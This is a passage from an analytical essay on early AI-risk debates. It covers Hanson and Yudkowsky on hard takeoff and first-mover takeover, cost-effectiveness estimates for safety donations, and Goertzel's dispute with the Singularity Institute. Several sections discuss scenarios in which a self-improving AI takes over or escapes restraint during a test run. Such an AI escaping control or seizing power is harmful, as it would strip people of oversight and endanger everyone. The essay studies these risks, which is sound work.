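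Hanson also thought the first-mover idea could do harm. A group that believes the winner will take everything has a reason to share nothing and to treat other projects as enemies, which gives those projects a reason to treat it the same way. He said that a plan to build an AI that takes over the world sounded like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky objected that the Friendly AI project had not attacked anyone, and that he had designed Coherent Extrapolated Volition partly so that well-meaning people would have no reason to fight over whose AI to build. Hanson replied that even if new AIs can't take over easily, projects that announce such plans could cause serious conflict. Belief in the first-mover premise can therefore add to the danger even if the premise is false, and Yudkowsky's claim that the work can only help leaves out this risk.

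### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was extrapolating economic growth past the point where its cause changes. Human brains have produced all economic growth so far, and they have hardly changed since the invention of farming. Computers have improved at a steady rate while the engineers who design them have kept thinking at the same speed, but there is no reason to expect the same rate from engineers who think a million times faster.

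Yudkowsky used a wheelbarrow to illustrate how self-improvement changes the rate of progress. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, the distance grows linearly, but if its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. Evolution improved animals while its own process improved little, and scientists improve their knowledge without redesigning their brains. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting would make already accelerating progress faster than exponential. He did not consider Engelbart's mouse a fair comparison with such an AI, because the mouse did little to make Engelbart's brain better at inventing things.

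He also expected the gains to stay with the AI that made them. AI programs of the time could share raw data, such as records of chess games, but could rarely share what they had learned. Two AIs with different designs would store their ideas in different forms, and it would be much easier for an AI to improve its own code than to adapt the improvement for another AI. Even if AIs traded improvements freely and grew more powerful together, he thought humans would be left out, because nobody can install an upgrade in a biological brain.

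Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes to the process that does the improving matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth much more than farming or industry did. According to Hanson's figures, the three increases were of similar size. The theory also seemed to credit writing with the rise of farming, but Hanson found it more plausible that farming had led to writing. These are fair points against the theory, though three or four events make a very short record. Hanson put the chance that the next change would not fit the pattern at between a quarter and a half.

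Yudkowsky and Hanson never resolved their disagreement. Yudkowsky couldn't quantify his argument and didn't try to, and Hanson distrusted concepts that Yudkowsky had devised himself and nobody had yet applied to other problems.

### What the debate implies for early research

Safety research could save many lives in expectation whether the chance of a fatal takeover is 10% or 1%. Suppose again that a research programme removes a thousandth of the risk and gets credit for half of that. At 10%, the programme saves 400,000 lives in expectation. At 1%, it saves 40,000, which is still a lot for a small group of researchers. Hanson did agree that, if sudden takeover was likely and nobody could prevent other attempts, the only reasonable strategy was to try to build a friendly AI first.

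But Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how much early research can achieve. In Yudkowsky's view, the work has to be finished before the jump and no one can correct a mistake afterwards, so a year of research in 2008 might be worth more than anything done later. Hanson expected many organisations to build AIs over a period of years, with the rest of society watching. He asked, for example, whether an AI's creators could slow it down as it approached human level and find out what it wanted. If they can, researchers will have real systems to study, and much of the early theory will turn out to be unnecessary or about the wrong kind of machine. A donor who agreed with Hanson might reasonably save the money for later or spend it on institutions that help many AI developers and governments get along.

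Gradual growth can still be dangerous. If many companies' AIs all have slightly wrong goals, people can lose control of the future without any single AI taking over. On Hanson's view, early technical work is less urgent, but it matters more that most developers use its results.

### Wei Dai's objections and human enhancement

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, had argued since 2004, on different grounds, against the Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI itself. Dai restated the case in 2025 on the forum LessWrong. By then the Institute had given up the plan, mainly because alignment had proved harder than it had hoped. Dai argued that people could have known the plan was bad even without learning that alignment was so hard.

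The main objection was that a small team may face safety problems it can't recognise. The plan relied on the team's new and disputed answers to ethical questions, and the team intended to work fast and in secret, so few outsiders could find its mistakes. Dai compared this with cryptography, a far simpler and better understood problem than Friendly AI. Experts have published security proofs for widely used systems, and other experts with every incentive to find flaws have checked them, yet people have still broken some of those systems years later because the proofs relied on false assumptions. Dai thought it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen well short of working, because otherwise the Institute would have had a high chance of destroying the world. The plan would also have put a few people in a position to seize enormous power and exposed everyone else to a risk they hadn't agreed to.

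As an alternative, Dai had proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of the highest intelligence, and trying to delay all serious AI projects until those people were old enough to work on the problem.

Yudkowsky had considered human enhancement as a rival strategy before he published his chapter. Yudkowsky (2006), the draft, had a whole section on it, which he cut to a paragraph for the printed version. He mostly discussed scanning a human brain into a computer and then upgrading it. He compared this with enlarging a living bird to the size of a 747 instead of building the aircraft from scratch. Anyone able to do it would already understand so much about brains, and have so much computing power, that building an AI would be easier. He gave other reasons that apply to milder methods too:

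- Making average people clever wouldn't help much, because the world already has geniuses it could set to work on the problem. Only minds beyond the best human ones would add something new.
- Brains are easy to upset, and an enhanced person who went insane could be dangerous.
- Regulators might forbid the experiments, and even geniuses take years to learn a subject.

He did not claim to be sure of this, and said he might switch jobs if somebody found a method easier and safer than AI. But he would not stop working on Friendly AI in the hope that enhanced humans would do it better. He reasoned that his work would have done no harm if AI turned out to be much harder than enhancing humans, but that waiting could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier.

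Dai's proposal avoids the 747 objection because embryo selection doesn't require understanding how a brain works. Time is the bigger difficulty, since a child born in 2004 would be only 22 in 2026, and nobody in 2004 knew how to select embryos for exceptional intelligence. The proposal therefore depends on the delay. In the terms of Yudkowsky's chapter, enhancement is a local strategy that works only alongside a majoritarian or unanimous one.

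People who replied to Dai in 2025 raised a different problem. One commenter pointed out that most existing geniuses don't work on AI safety, and that those who work on AI have probably done more to advance dangerous systems than safe ones. More geniuses might speed up everything, so that humanity reached the same bad outcome sooner. Parents or scientists could try to select for good judgement as well as intelligence, but the science for this doesn't exist, and there's no reason to think most parents would choose the traits that reduce the risk. This is a strong objection to enhancement by itself, but a weaker one to Dai's full proposal, because the extra geniuses couldn't speed up AI research that everyone had agreed to delay.

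The same commenter accepted that the Institute's plan had most of the faults Dai described, but thought that any project would have them. Somebody was going to build superintelligence eventually, and a large international laboratory would also have ignored problems it couldn't see and relied on unproven ideas about ethics. The commenter doubted Dai's suggestion that the plan helped to start the race between AI companies, because DeepMind's founders probably never expected the Institute to succeed. In the commenter's view, if Yudkowsky sped up the race, he did so by telling people how important superintelligence would be and by introducing DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, both of which he could have done without planning to build anything.

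Another commenter argued that a team can try to solve the problem and, if it fails, not switch the machine on. Dai replied that the team can't trust its own checking. The commenter answered that many amateurs overrate their home-made security systems, but this doesn't prove that an expert can never know when one is secure. That is true, but security experts learned what to trust by watching thousands of systems fail, and a team that gets a single attempt at superintelligence has no such record.

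### Several companies close together

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all near the front of AI development with systems of roughly similar ability, and the best Chinese developers are not far behind. This looks much more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. Companies hire each other's staff and use related designs, and a newcomer can train its model on a better model's answers. Yudkowsky expected that it would be very hard for AIs to pass on what they had learned, but training on another system's answers transfers a good deal of it without any need to understand that system's code.

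Progress has also followed a path that he said in a December 2008 post would count against his theory. On that path, programmers push an AI to human level and somewhat beyond while it does little to modify itself, and it keeps improving smoothly without understanding its own workings. The leading systems of 2026 have passed human experts at some kinds of research, mainly because companies kept training larger and better models. The path may still end in a jump, but getting this far without one should lower confidence in the theory.

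Yudkowsky was right about other things. Hanson thought that emulations of human brains would probably arrive before other kinds of machine intelligence, but they are still a long way off. Yudkowsky also doubted that developers could get human-like performance in one field, such as biological research, without building a mind that could learn many others. A single AI model can now write software, answer medical questions and do mathematics.

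The first-mover premise can hold even in a close race, because it depends on how the size of the lead compares with the time needed to turn it into control. In Yudkowsky's protein example, the winner was only days ahead. If the best company is three months ahead and its AI can become unbeatable in a week, the other companies are too late, but they still have time to catch up if it needs two years. AI systems already do part of the research that goes into their successors, so the time needed to gain control could become shorter, though nobody has measured how short.

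Some researchers still plan for a decisive lead, though they often imagine a country holding it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers a case in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get their way against everyone else. If both dislike gambling, each should prefer a guaranteed share of the future's resources to an even chance of getting nearly everything or almost nothing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by a misaligned AI. Technical safety research may not help prevent takeover by people, since an AI that reliably obeys its owners also makes them more powerful.

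The local strategy has held up less well than the premise behind it. Yudkowsky did not expect a Friendly AI team to need the supercomputers of its day, and he considered $100 million a large sum. The leading companies now spend billions of dollars a year on computing, so a small charity has almost no chance of building the first superintelligence. Its researchers can affect the outcome only if the companies adopt their methods. While several companies are about level, nobody knows which will be first, so all of them have to be careful. That is closer to a majoritarian strategy than a local one, although perhaps only half a dozen companies and the governments that regulate them have to agree.

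## The 2009 estimate of eight lives saved per dollar

If a small team could make the first superintelligence safe for something like $100 million, each dollar it received should save many lives. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, Anna Salamon, who had recently joined the Institute's research staff, estimated that each dollar would save about eight.

She gave the summit's first and last talks. In the first, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she restated the Institute's case and argued that control was difficult but possible, because designers only have to build one mind they can predict.

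In the last talk, Salamon wanted people to write down rough numbers before choosing what to do with their lives, and she used AI as her example. According to The New Atlantis (2009), whose reporter was in the audience, she put the risk from AI at 7% and the number of people affected at about 7 billion. After some further steps, which the reporter says she went through quickly, she told the audience that half a day of work would save about 800 lives, and that $100 would save about the same number. She ended by urging people to fund AI research and the Institute.

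The most important factor is how much of the risk a dollar removes, which can be calculated from the estimate's inputs and result. A 7% risk to 7 billion people is 490 million expected deaths. At eight lives saved per dollar, about $61 million would remove the entire risk if every dollar did as much good as the first.

The estimate of eight lives per dollar is even more optimistic than the Institute's own plan. If $100 million were certain to produce a Friendly AI, it would save 4.9 lives per dollar. With a 10% chance of success, it would save about half a life per dollar. Reaching eight requires the first dollars to do much more good than the average dollar. This is possible, since early money can train the first researchers and persuade others to give, but it is an extra assumption.

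### The reception and the dispute over quoting it

The New Atlantis's reporter found the calculation silly. The figure came up again when the Singularity Institute (2011) announced that a group of donors would match up to $125,000 in gifts. At eight lives per dollar, the combined $250,000 in gifts and matching funds would have saved two million people. One reader on the forum LessWrong said that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a result like that is probably wrong. Another, Peter Wildeford, said he would give his money to the Institute if the claim was true.

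*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a forum post inspired by Salamon's talk, made its own estimate. It gave a 20% chance to a world where intelligence is simple and AI improves fast, and 60% to one where intelligence is messy and AI improves slowly. The two worlds mattered about equally but called for different actions. Supporting research on simple, clean designs while discouraging work on messy ones could do harm if the first powerful AI was going to be messy anyway. Salamon's single figure does not account for this kind of effect.

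In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of MIRI, published a list of quotations that included one attributed to Salamon, claiming "8 lives saved per dollar" donated to MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, objected that this left out Salamon's advice to her audience not to trust the calculation too much and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. Others added that she had estimated the value of work towards a good outcome in general, not of donations to one charity.

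Kruel's defenders answered that the figure had been on a slide and was plainly one of the talk's main points. They could also have cited what Salamon said right after the warning, that she had discussed the estimate with many people and the bargain seemed robust. She thought the figure might be ten times lower if AI improved gradually, but that this would still be an extraordinary amount of good for the money. Muehlhauser disagreed, and Salamon then agreed with him, saying that her estimate had fallen since 2009, though it was still high, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

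Kruel's version was unfair because it attached the number to MIRI alone and presented a rough estimate as an unqualified claim. But the whole passage would have given readers much the same impression of how confident Salamon was in 2009.

### Paying for papers that persuade researchers

A group at one of the Institute's training camps produced an even higher number by a different route, although they didn't notice. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* describes a model in which one AI researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, has the insight that leads to AGI. Humanity survives if that researcher takes safety seriously and dies out otherwise. The way to save lives is therefore to persuade as many researchers as possible, and the group proposed to do this with good papers in the right journals. They assumed:

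- a 10% risk from AI,
- that 100 papers would win over 30% of researchers,
- that each paper would cost $100,000, about the price of employing a graduate student for a year.

The programme costs $10 million and lowers the risk by three percentage points (30% of 10%), so each dollar lowers it by 3 in a billion, as the post says. The post then multiplies this by 7 billion people and gets "a little over two" lives per dollar, but the correct result is 21.

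The group found even two lives per dollar suspiciously high. They looked for a reason to cut the estimate by a factor of a thousand, which would have brought it in line with an ordinary good charity, but couldn't find one. With the arithmetic corrected, they needed to cut it by a factor of ten thousand.

Yudkowsky, who had not been at the meeting, thought the model left out the difficulty of building a safe AI. A researcher who worries about safety doesn't necessarily know how to build one, and might have to abandon a brilliant design and start again on a much harder one. If the researcher drops out instead, the next person builds the dangerous AI a little later. Yudkowsky concluded that persuading academics only delays dangerous AI slightly. Another commenter pointed out that competition favours reckless projects, so the winning project won't be a random one. The commenter added that if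 safety turned out to be easy, any group able to build AGI would probably take the precautions without being told.

The best defence of the papers came from a reader who thought the group had described the wrong benefit. The reader argued that researchers who read the papers might start working on the safety problem themselves, and that universities have far more clever people than the Institute could ever hire. That is a good reason to write the papers, but it doesn't help much in estimating what a dollar achieves. Nearly all of these objections concern R, the share of the risk that the work removes, and S, the share of the effect that nobody else would have produced, and none of them requires doubting the 10%.

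### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. You think the chance that the threat is real is one in a trillion. If the stranger threatens a million people, the expected harm is a millionth of a person, and you can refuse. But the stranger can name a bigger number. At a thousand trillion people, the expected harm is a thousand people, and by this reasoning you should hand over the money.

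Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. The mugger can always name a larger number, and unless the probability you assign to the threat falls at least as fast as the number grows, some threat will be large enough to make you pay. Most people think that paying would be absurd, but they disagree about which step of the reasoning is wrong.

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky thought arguments for charities like the Institute often had the same fault. He had met many people who believed that preventing human extinction must be the best cause because any imaginable chance of success would be enough to justify it. He responded in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), and applied his response to the Institute in 2012.

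### Karnofsky's argument for using a prior

Karnofsky began by comparing a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Almost everyone would trust the second more, but ranking by average score alone puts the first one ahead. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to every beer. Under that rule, three perfect reviews give a score of about 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give about 4.70.

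The imaginary reviews represent a prior, which is what you believe about something before you see the particular evidence. Karnofsky argued that donors should treat cost-effectiveness estimates the same way. Donors have some idea of how much good a donation usually does, and a rough estimate should change that idea only a little.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the case where both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is x with an error of standard deviation e, the combined expected value is:

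(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

This is an average of the two figures, weighted toward the more reliable one. Suppose you expect a typical donation to do 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate then puts a particular donation at 1,000 units, but its error has a standard deviation of 1,000. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of one millionth, so the combined value is about 1.001. If the error's standard deviation were only 10, the combined value would be nearly 11.

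To apply the formula to the mugger, Karnofsky took a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and supposed that the error in a claim is as large as the claim itself. A claim of X then has an expected value of X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. A mugger who makes a large claim even larger therefore lowers its expected value.

It also explains why Karnofsky distrusted discounts that look cautious. People who suspect a figure is too high often divide it by ten or a hundred and find that the charity still looks better than the alternatives. Salamon did this when she allowed for gradual progress, and so did the training-camp group when they looked for a missing factor of a thousand. Even allowing for a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless only divides it by 10,000, and a large enough estimate would still favor the charity. In Karnofsky's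 model, the right discount has no fixed limit and depends on how far the claim is from ordinary experience and how rough the estimate is.

Muehlhauser made a related point in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest is usually too high, because it tends to be one that erred upward. For example, if ten charities all do exactly average good and the estimates have a typical error of 1 unit, the best-looking one will appear to be about 1.5 units above average. A donor who chooses the charity with the highest estimate of lives saved per dollar should therefore expect it to save fewer than estimated.

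### Replies to Karnofsky

The philosopher Toby Ord accepted that estimates need a prior but not that it should be a bell curve. A bell curve has such thin tails that using one as the prior more or less rules out extraordinary opportunities in advance. In the example above, a donation that really did 1,000 units of good would be 999 standard deviations above the mean. The prior makes that so improbable that no realistic evidence could establish it.

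Karnofsky noted that the same analysis also works with the logarithms of the quantities, measuring differences in factors of ten. This version discounts large claims less. Suppose a donor thinks that $4,000 typically saves a life and that charities often differ from this by a factor of ten in either direction. Salamon's eight lives per dollar is 32,000 times better than the typical figure. If the donor thinks Salamon's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, the formula moves the typical figure about a fifth of the way towards it on the logarithmic scale, to one life per $500. The average effect is higher still, at about one life per $60, because it includes a small chance of a very large effect. Both figures are less than 1% of Salamon's estimate, but the donor should still prefer the Institute.

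The width of the prior is just as hard to settle. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, David Barry took a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and placed that treatment among the best 5% of such charities. A typical charity of this type would then spend about $4,500 to save a life if charities vary as widely as he took GiveWell to believe, but only about $260 if they vary as little as GiveWell's critics seemed to think. Karnofsky agreed that he couldn't justify a particular prior. He thought his intuition took in more information than any formula he could write down, and preferred to state it openly as an intuition. But people's intuitions about superintelligence differ enormously, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

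Ord also complained that Karnofsky had failed to distinguish the goal of maximising expected value from a careless way of calculating it. Amodei replied that the goal might be correct in the abstract, but that explicit calculations were usually a bad way to pursue it, just as economists don't model an economy's atoms even though physics applies to them. Karnofsky proposed looking for several unrelated arguments that support the same conclusion, since their errors are less likely to be in the same direction.

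Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with the mugger. He denied that the Institute's case depended on tiny probabilities, because he thought AI was likely to be dangerous and that good work had a reasonable chance of helping. A 7% risk is not tiny, but one gift changes it very little. If $100 saves 800 people out of 7 billion, it lowers the risk by about one in nine million.

Voting has the same structure. One vote almost never decides an election, but all the votes together do, and nobody calls voting a Pascal's mugging. The comparison works only if safety researchers as a group can remove a good part of the risk. Someone who thinks unlimited funding would remove just 1% of it has much more reason to be suspicious of the argument.

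### Greaves and MacAskill's figures

A decade later, Greaves and MacAskill used the method in academic philosophy with far more cautious inputs. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), they argued that the best options in our most important decisions are those that do the most for the far future. They compared insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000 (0.025 lives per $100), with several ways of protecting the future.

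For AI, they assumed at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the next century. This is deliberately low, since the surveys they cite put it at around 5%. They also assumed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. The money would then lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, and each $100 would lower it by 1 in a trillion. The number of lives this saves depends on how many people the future holds:

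- With 10²⁴ future lives, their main estimate, $100 saves a trillion.
- With 10¹⁸, it saves a million.
- With 10¹⁴, which roughly means that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, it saves 100.

Even the last figure is 4,000 times better than bednets. But if only the 8 billion people alive today count, $100 saves 0.008 lives, or one per $12,500, and bednets are three times better. So the conclusion depends on counting future people, unlike Salamon's, which counted only the living and still came to 800 lives per $100.

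Salamon's estimate is about 100,000 times higher than Greaves and MacAskill's on the same basis. Nearly all of the difference arises because she put the risk 70 times higher and thought a dollar could remove about 1,600 times as large a share of it. Later spending suggests that she was much too optimistic. Greaves and MacAskill reported that Open Philanthropy alone was spending a little under $30 million a year on AI safety and policy by 2020. At Salamon's rate, less than three years of that spending would have removed the entire risk, and hardly anyone in the field thinks it did.

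Their own 1% is a judgement too, and they wrote that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates. They also took the charge of Pascal's mugging seriously. The objection, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes it, is that it might seem fanatical to spend $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the same money would almost certainly help many people. One of their answers is that any rule for ignoring small chances of huge benefits has implausible consequences of its own. That may be true, but it doesn't help a donor who doubts that the chance is really 1 in 100,000.

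### Thorstad's objections to astronomical value

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad accepted, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully and that expected value is the right guide. He objected to the number of future lives that writers use in their calculations. He began with Bostrom's calculation that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation.

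Thorstad replied that those lives will exist only if humanity survives every one of the next ten million centuries. Humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of that. Many people who make this argument put the risk in the present century at 15% to 20%. Researchers today may lower the risk over the next few decades, but they have little control over the risk a thousand centuries from now.

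The level of risk from other sources matters for the same reason. Suppose humanity faces the same total risk in every century. If that risk is 20%, humanity can expect only a few more centuries after surviving this one. If the risk doubles, a programme that removes 1% of this century's total risk removes twice as many percentage points, but the future it protects is half as long. The two effects cancel, so the programme is worth 1% of one century of human life whatever the level of risk. Thorstad's other paper, *High risk, low reward*, concludes that pessimism about humanity's prospects can weaken the case for protecting them.

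Thorstad tested this on a published estimate for biosecurity, in which spending $250 billion removes 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe. In one version of the original model, this spending saves a year of life for between $18 and $50. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also reduces the risk for only one century, the cost rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad gives a figure of about $100 for the best global health charities.

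The same correction greatly reduces the AI figures. If 10 billion people live in each century and the total risk stays at 20%, $100 of AI safety spending saves 0.05 lives instead of 100 on Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions. That is still twice as good as bednets, but a small change in any of the guesses would reverse the ranking.

Advocates can still reach the larger estimates if the danger is temporary. If the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this century, humanity can expect to last about a million years, which restores the estimate of 100 lives. Thorstad thinks this "time of perils" hypothesis has little support. AI is probably the risk that fits it best, because a superintelligence that shared human goals might protect people from every other danger, as Bostrom argued in 2002. With asteroids or pandemics, something else would have to lower the risk afterwards. But a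 donor who relies on this argument assumes both that safety research will succeed and that the resulting AI will keep humanity safe for thousands of centuries.

### Jones's economic model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones left future generations out of his main calculation. He started from the value that US government agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person. He also pointed to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

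In the baseline version of Jones's model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones found that the best policy was to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. He then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was worth spending at least 1%. In 33% of the runs, the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was small or the spending did too little to reduce it.

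These percentages are hard to reconcile with the inputs. At 15.8% of GDP a year, each American pays about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, so the policy costs about four times what it gains. Jones seems to have measured the value of a life in years of consumption but counted ten years of spending as one. With all ten years counted, even the first dollars spent save lives at about $25 million each, so the best amount to spend at the baseline is nothing. The abstract of the published chapter still says that Jones found spending at least 1% of GDP justified in most of the cases he considered.

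The broader argument may still hold, because the baseline is extremely pessimistic about what money can do, as a comparison with the earlier estimates shows. The last column counts only people alive today, and for Jones only Americans.

| Estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Cost of removing the first 1% of that risk | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon | 7% | $600,000 | 800 |
| *Safety Culture* | 10% | $330,000 | 2,100 |
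| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.1% | $1 billion | 0.008 |
| Jones, baseline | 1% | about $840 billion | 0.000004 |

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of 100, but estimates of the cost of reducing it differ by a factor of about 2.5 million. If $1 billion removed 1% of the risk in Jones's model, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, it would save about 34,000 American lives in expectation, compared with about 40 at Jones's own baseline rate. Saving 34,000 lives would cost roughly $29,000 each, which would make it one of the best purchases a government could make by the standard of $10 million per life.

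## Ben Goertzel's objection from inside the Institute, 2010–2012

All of these estimates assume that money can buy useful safety research before anyone has built the systems it concerns. Ben Goertzel, who knew the Institute well, doubted this. In 2008 the Institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, and Goertzel took the title of Director of Research. OpenCog was the only Institute research he directed, and he gave up the title some time after the Institute lost interest in the project. He was still an adviser to the Institute in 2010.

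In 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about his AI work, and many readers who shared the Institute's views objected in the comments. Many of them hoped that his OpenCog project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One wrote that going ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

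### The Scary Idea and its premises

The Scary Idea is that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but not that it probably would. The difference mattered to him because anyone who fully accepted the idea would have to stop building AGI, stop publishing theories of how to build it, and work only on a design they could prove safe.

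He had found no clear argument for the idea in the Institute's writings, so he put one together from what its supporters had told him. It had four premises, and he doubted all of them to some degree:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people. Goertzel found this fairly plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings.
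- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon drift towards values with little or no respect for ours. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms.
- Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it will probably improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought this possible but couldn't estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual.
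- A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design. Goertzel had no strong opinion on the probability. He suspected that it depended on many features of the AGI, which researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he gave a better reply to the point about random minds, which was that nobody is proposing to build one. He wanted to give an AGI a Friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like way of thinking, and then raise it with care. This is a fair objection, since programmers can write a program that plays good chess even though hardly any possible programs do. The rarity of friendly minds is frightening only if there is also a reason to expect that programmers will fail to build one.

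Readers on LessWrong offered such a reason when discussing the post *Ben Goertzel* (2010). One commenter thought Goertzel had misdescribed the worry about fragile values. They said the main problem was getting human values into a machine in the first place, and that most AGI programmers underestimated how hard this would be. Goertzel described human values as "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", but he used this to argue against trying to formalise them. Values can be robust among people, who all have similar brains, and still be very hard to copy into a different kind of mind.

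There is still a case for safety research even if Goertzel was right that the Scary Idea is unproven. Someone who gave even odds to a hard takeoff, and even odds to such a takeoff ending in catastrophe, would put the risk at 25%, more than three times the figure Salamon had used in 2009. A risk that large justifies a good deal of research, provided the research works. The Scary Idea is needed only to support the stronger demand that people like Goertzel stop working on AGI.

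### Learning from early systems

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof holds only under assumptions about the physical world, and physicists sometimes revise those. Somebody would also have to define "safety" as a precise mathematical goal. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals as it rewrote itself, but it would need an impractical amount of computing power. He suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable.

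These doubts are a stronger objection to the Institute's proposal to prove AGI safe before building it than to its claim that AGI without such a proof would be deadly. If that claim is right and no proof is possible, people shouldn't build AGI at all.

Goertzel's own plan was to begin with limited systems, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters, robot butlers and helpers for scientists. Researchers would study these systems' thinking and ethical behavior, and would develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then know far more than it did in 2010, and would decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and prevent dangerous technology.

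On this view, theory done before the experiments is worth very little. If safety depends on features that only experiments can reveal, a theorist who works before then doesn't know which features to study, and may spend years on a kind of goal system that nobody ever builds. Early theory then removes almost none of the risk, however large the risk is. Goertzel wanted theory to grow alongside experiments instead. He also thought that waiting would do serious harm, because advanced AGI could cure diseases and extend life. He joked that if his critics could accuse him of mass murder, he could accuse anyone who held back beneficial AGI of "killing my grandma".

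The most serious reply in the LessWrong discussion was that the experiment itself could cause the disaster. An AI capable of improving itself might take off during a test run, so its programmers would have to find the dangerous mistakes without running the whole program. One commenter pointed out that untested software almost always has bugs, and that a bug in the part meant to keep people alive could be fatal. Another thought it crazy to give up testing. This commenter argued that anyone who could build an intelligent machine could also build a test environment to restrain it, and that while a careful team looked for a proof, some other team would probably finish first.

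Both sides were right about software, since programs do have bugs and programmers find most of them by running the programs. The disagreement depends on how suddenly AI will improve, because a sharp jump during one test might leave no chance to run another. Hanson sided with Goertzel on this in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, though he expected competition to produce machines with values we would dislike anyway.

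Yudkowsky had a different reason for starting early. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he had never had much hope of approaching a random AGI project thirty years later and handing it results that would make its AI safe, because the project would have to take safety seriously from the ground up. If he is right, lessons from experiments may come too late for a system whose basic design is already wrong. But this would also limit the value of early theory, which can help only if the people who eventually build AGI know about it and design their system around it.

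### An argument nobody had written down

When Goertzel complained that he couldn't find the Institute's argument, one LessWrong commenter suggested Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a global risk as the nearest thing to it. Another looked through the chapter's 44 pages and found nothing much like what Goertzel had asked for. Three days after Goertzel's post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish* asked the Institute to show the variables and formulas behind its estimates so that others could check them.

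The Institute still hadn't done so when Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, debated Goertzel between January and March 2012. Goertzel said that Michael Anissimov, a long-time staff member, had promised him a rigorous version of the argument and never delivered it. He also recalled Salamon telling a class at Rutgers University, where she was a guest lecturer in 2010, that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that random minds are rarely friendly. He answered that nobody was building a random mind, and she fell back on saying that the risk wasn't zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

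If his memory is accurate, she had replaced a claim that would give him a reason to stop work with one that applies to almost any new technology. "Almost sure" is also far from the 7% she had used the year before. The two are compatible only if she thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive or that somebody would probably make it safe in time.

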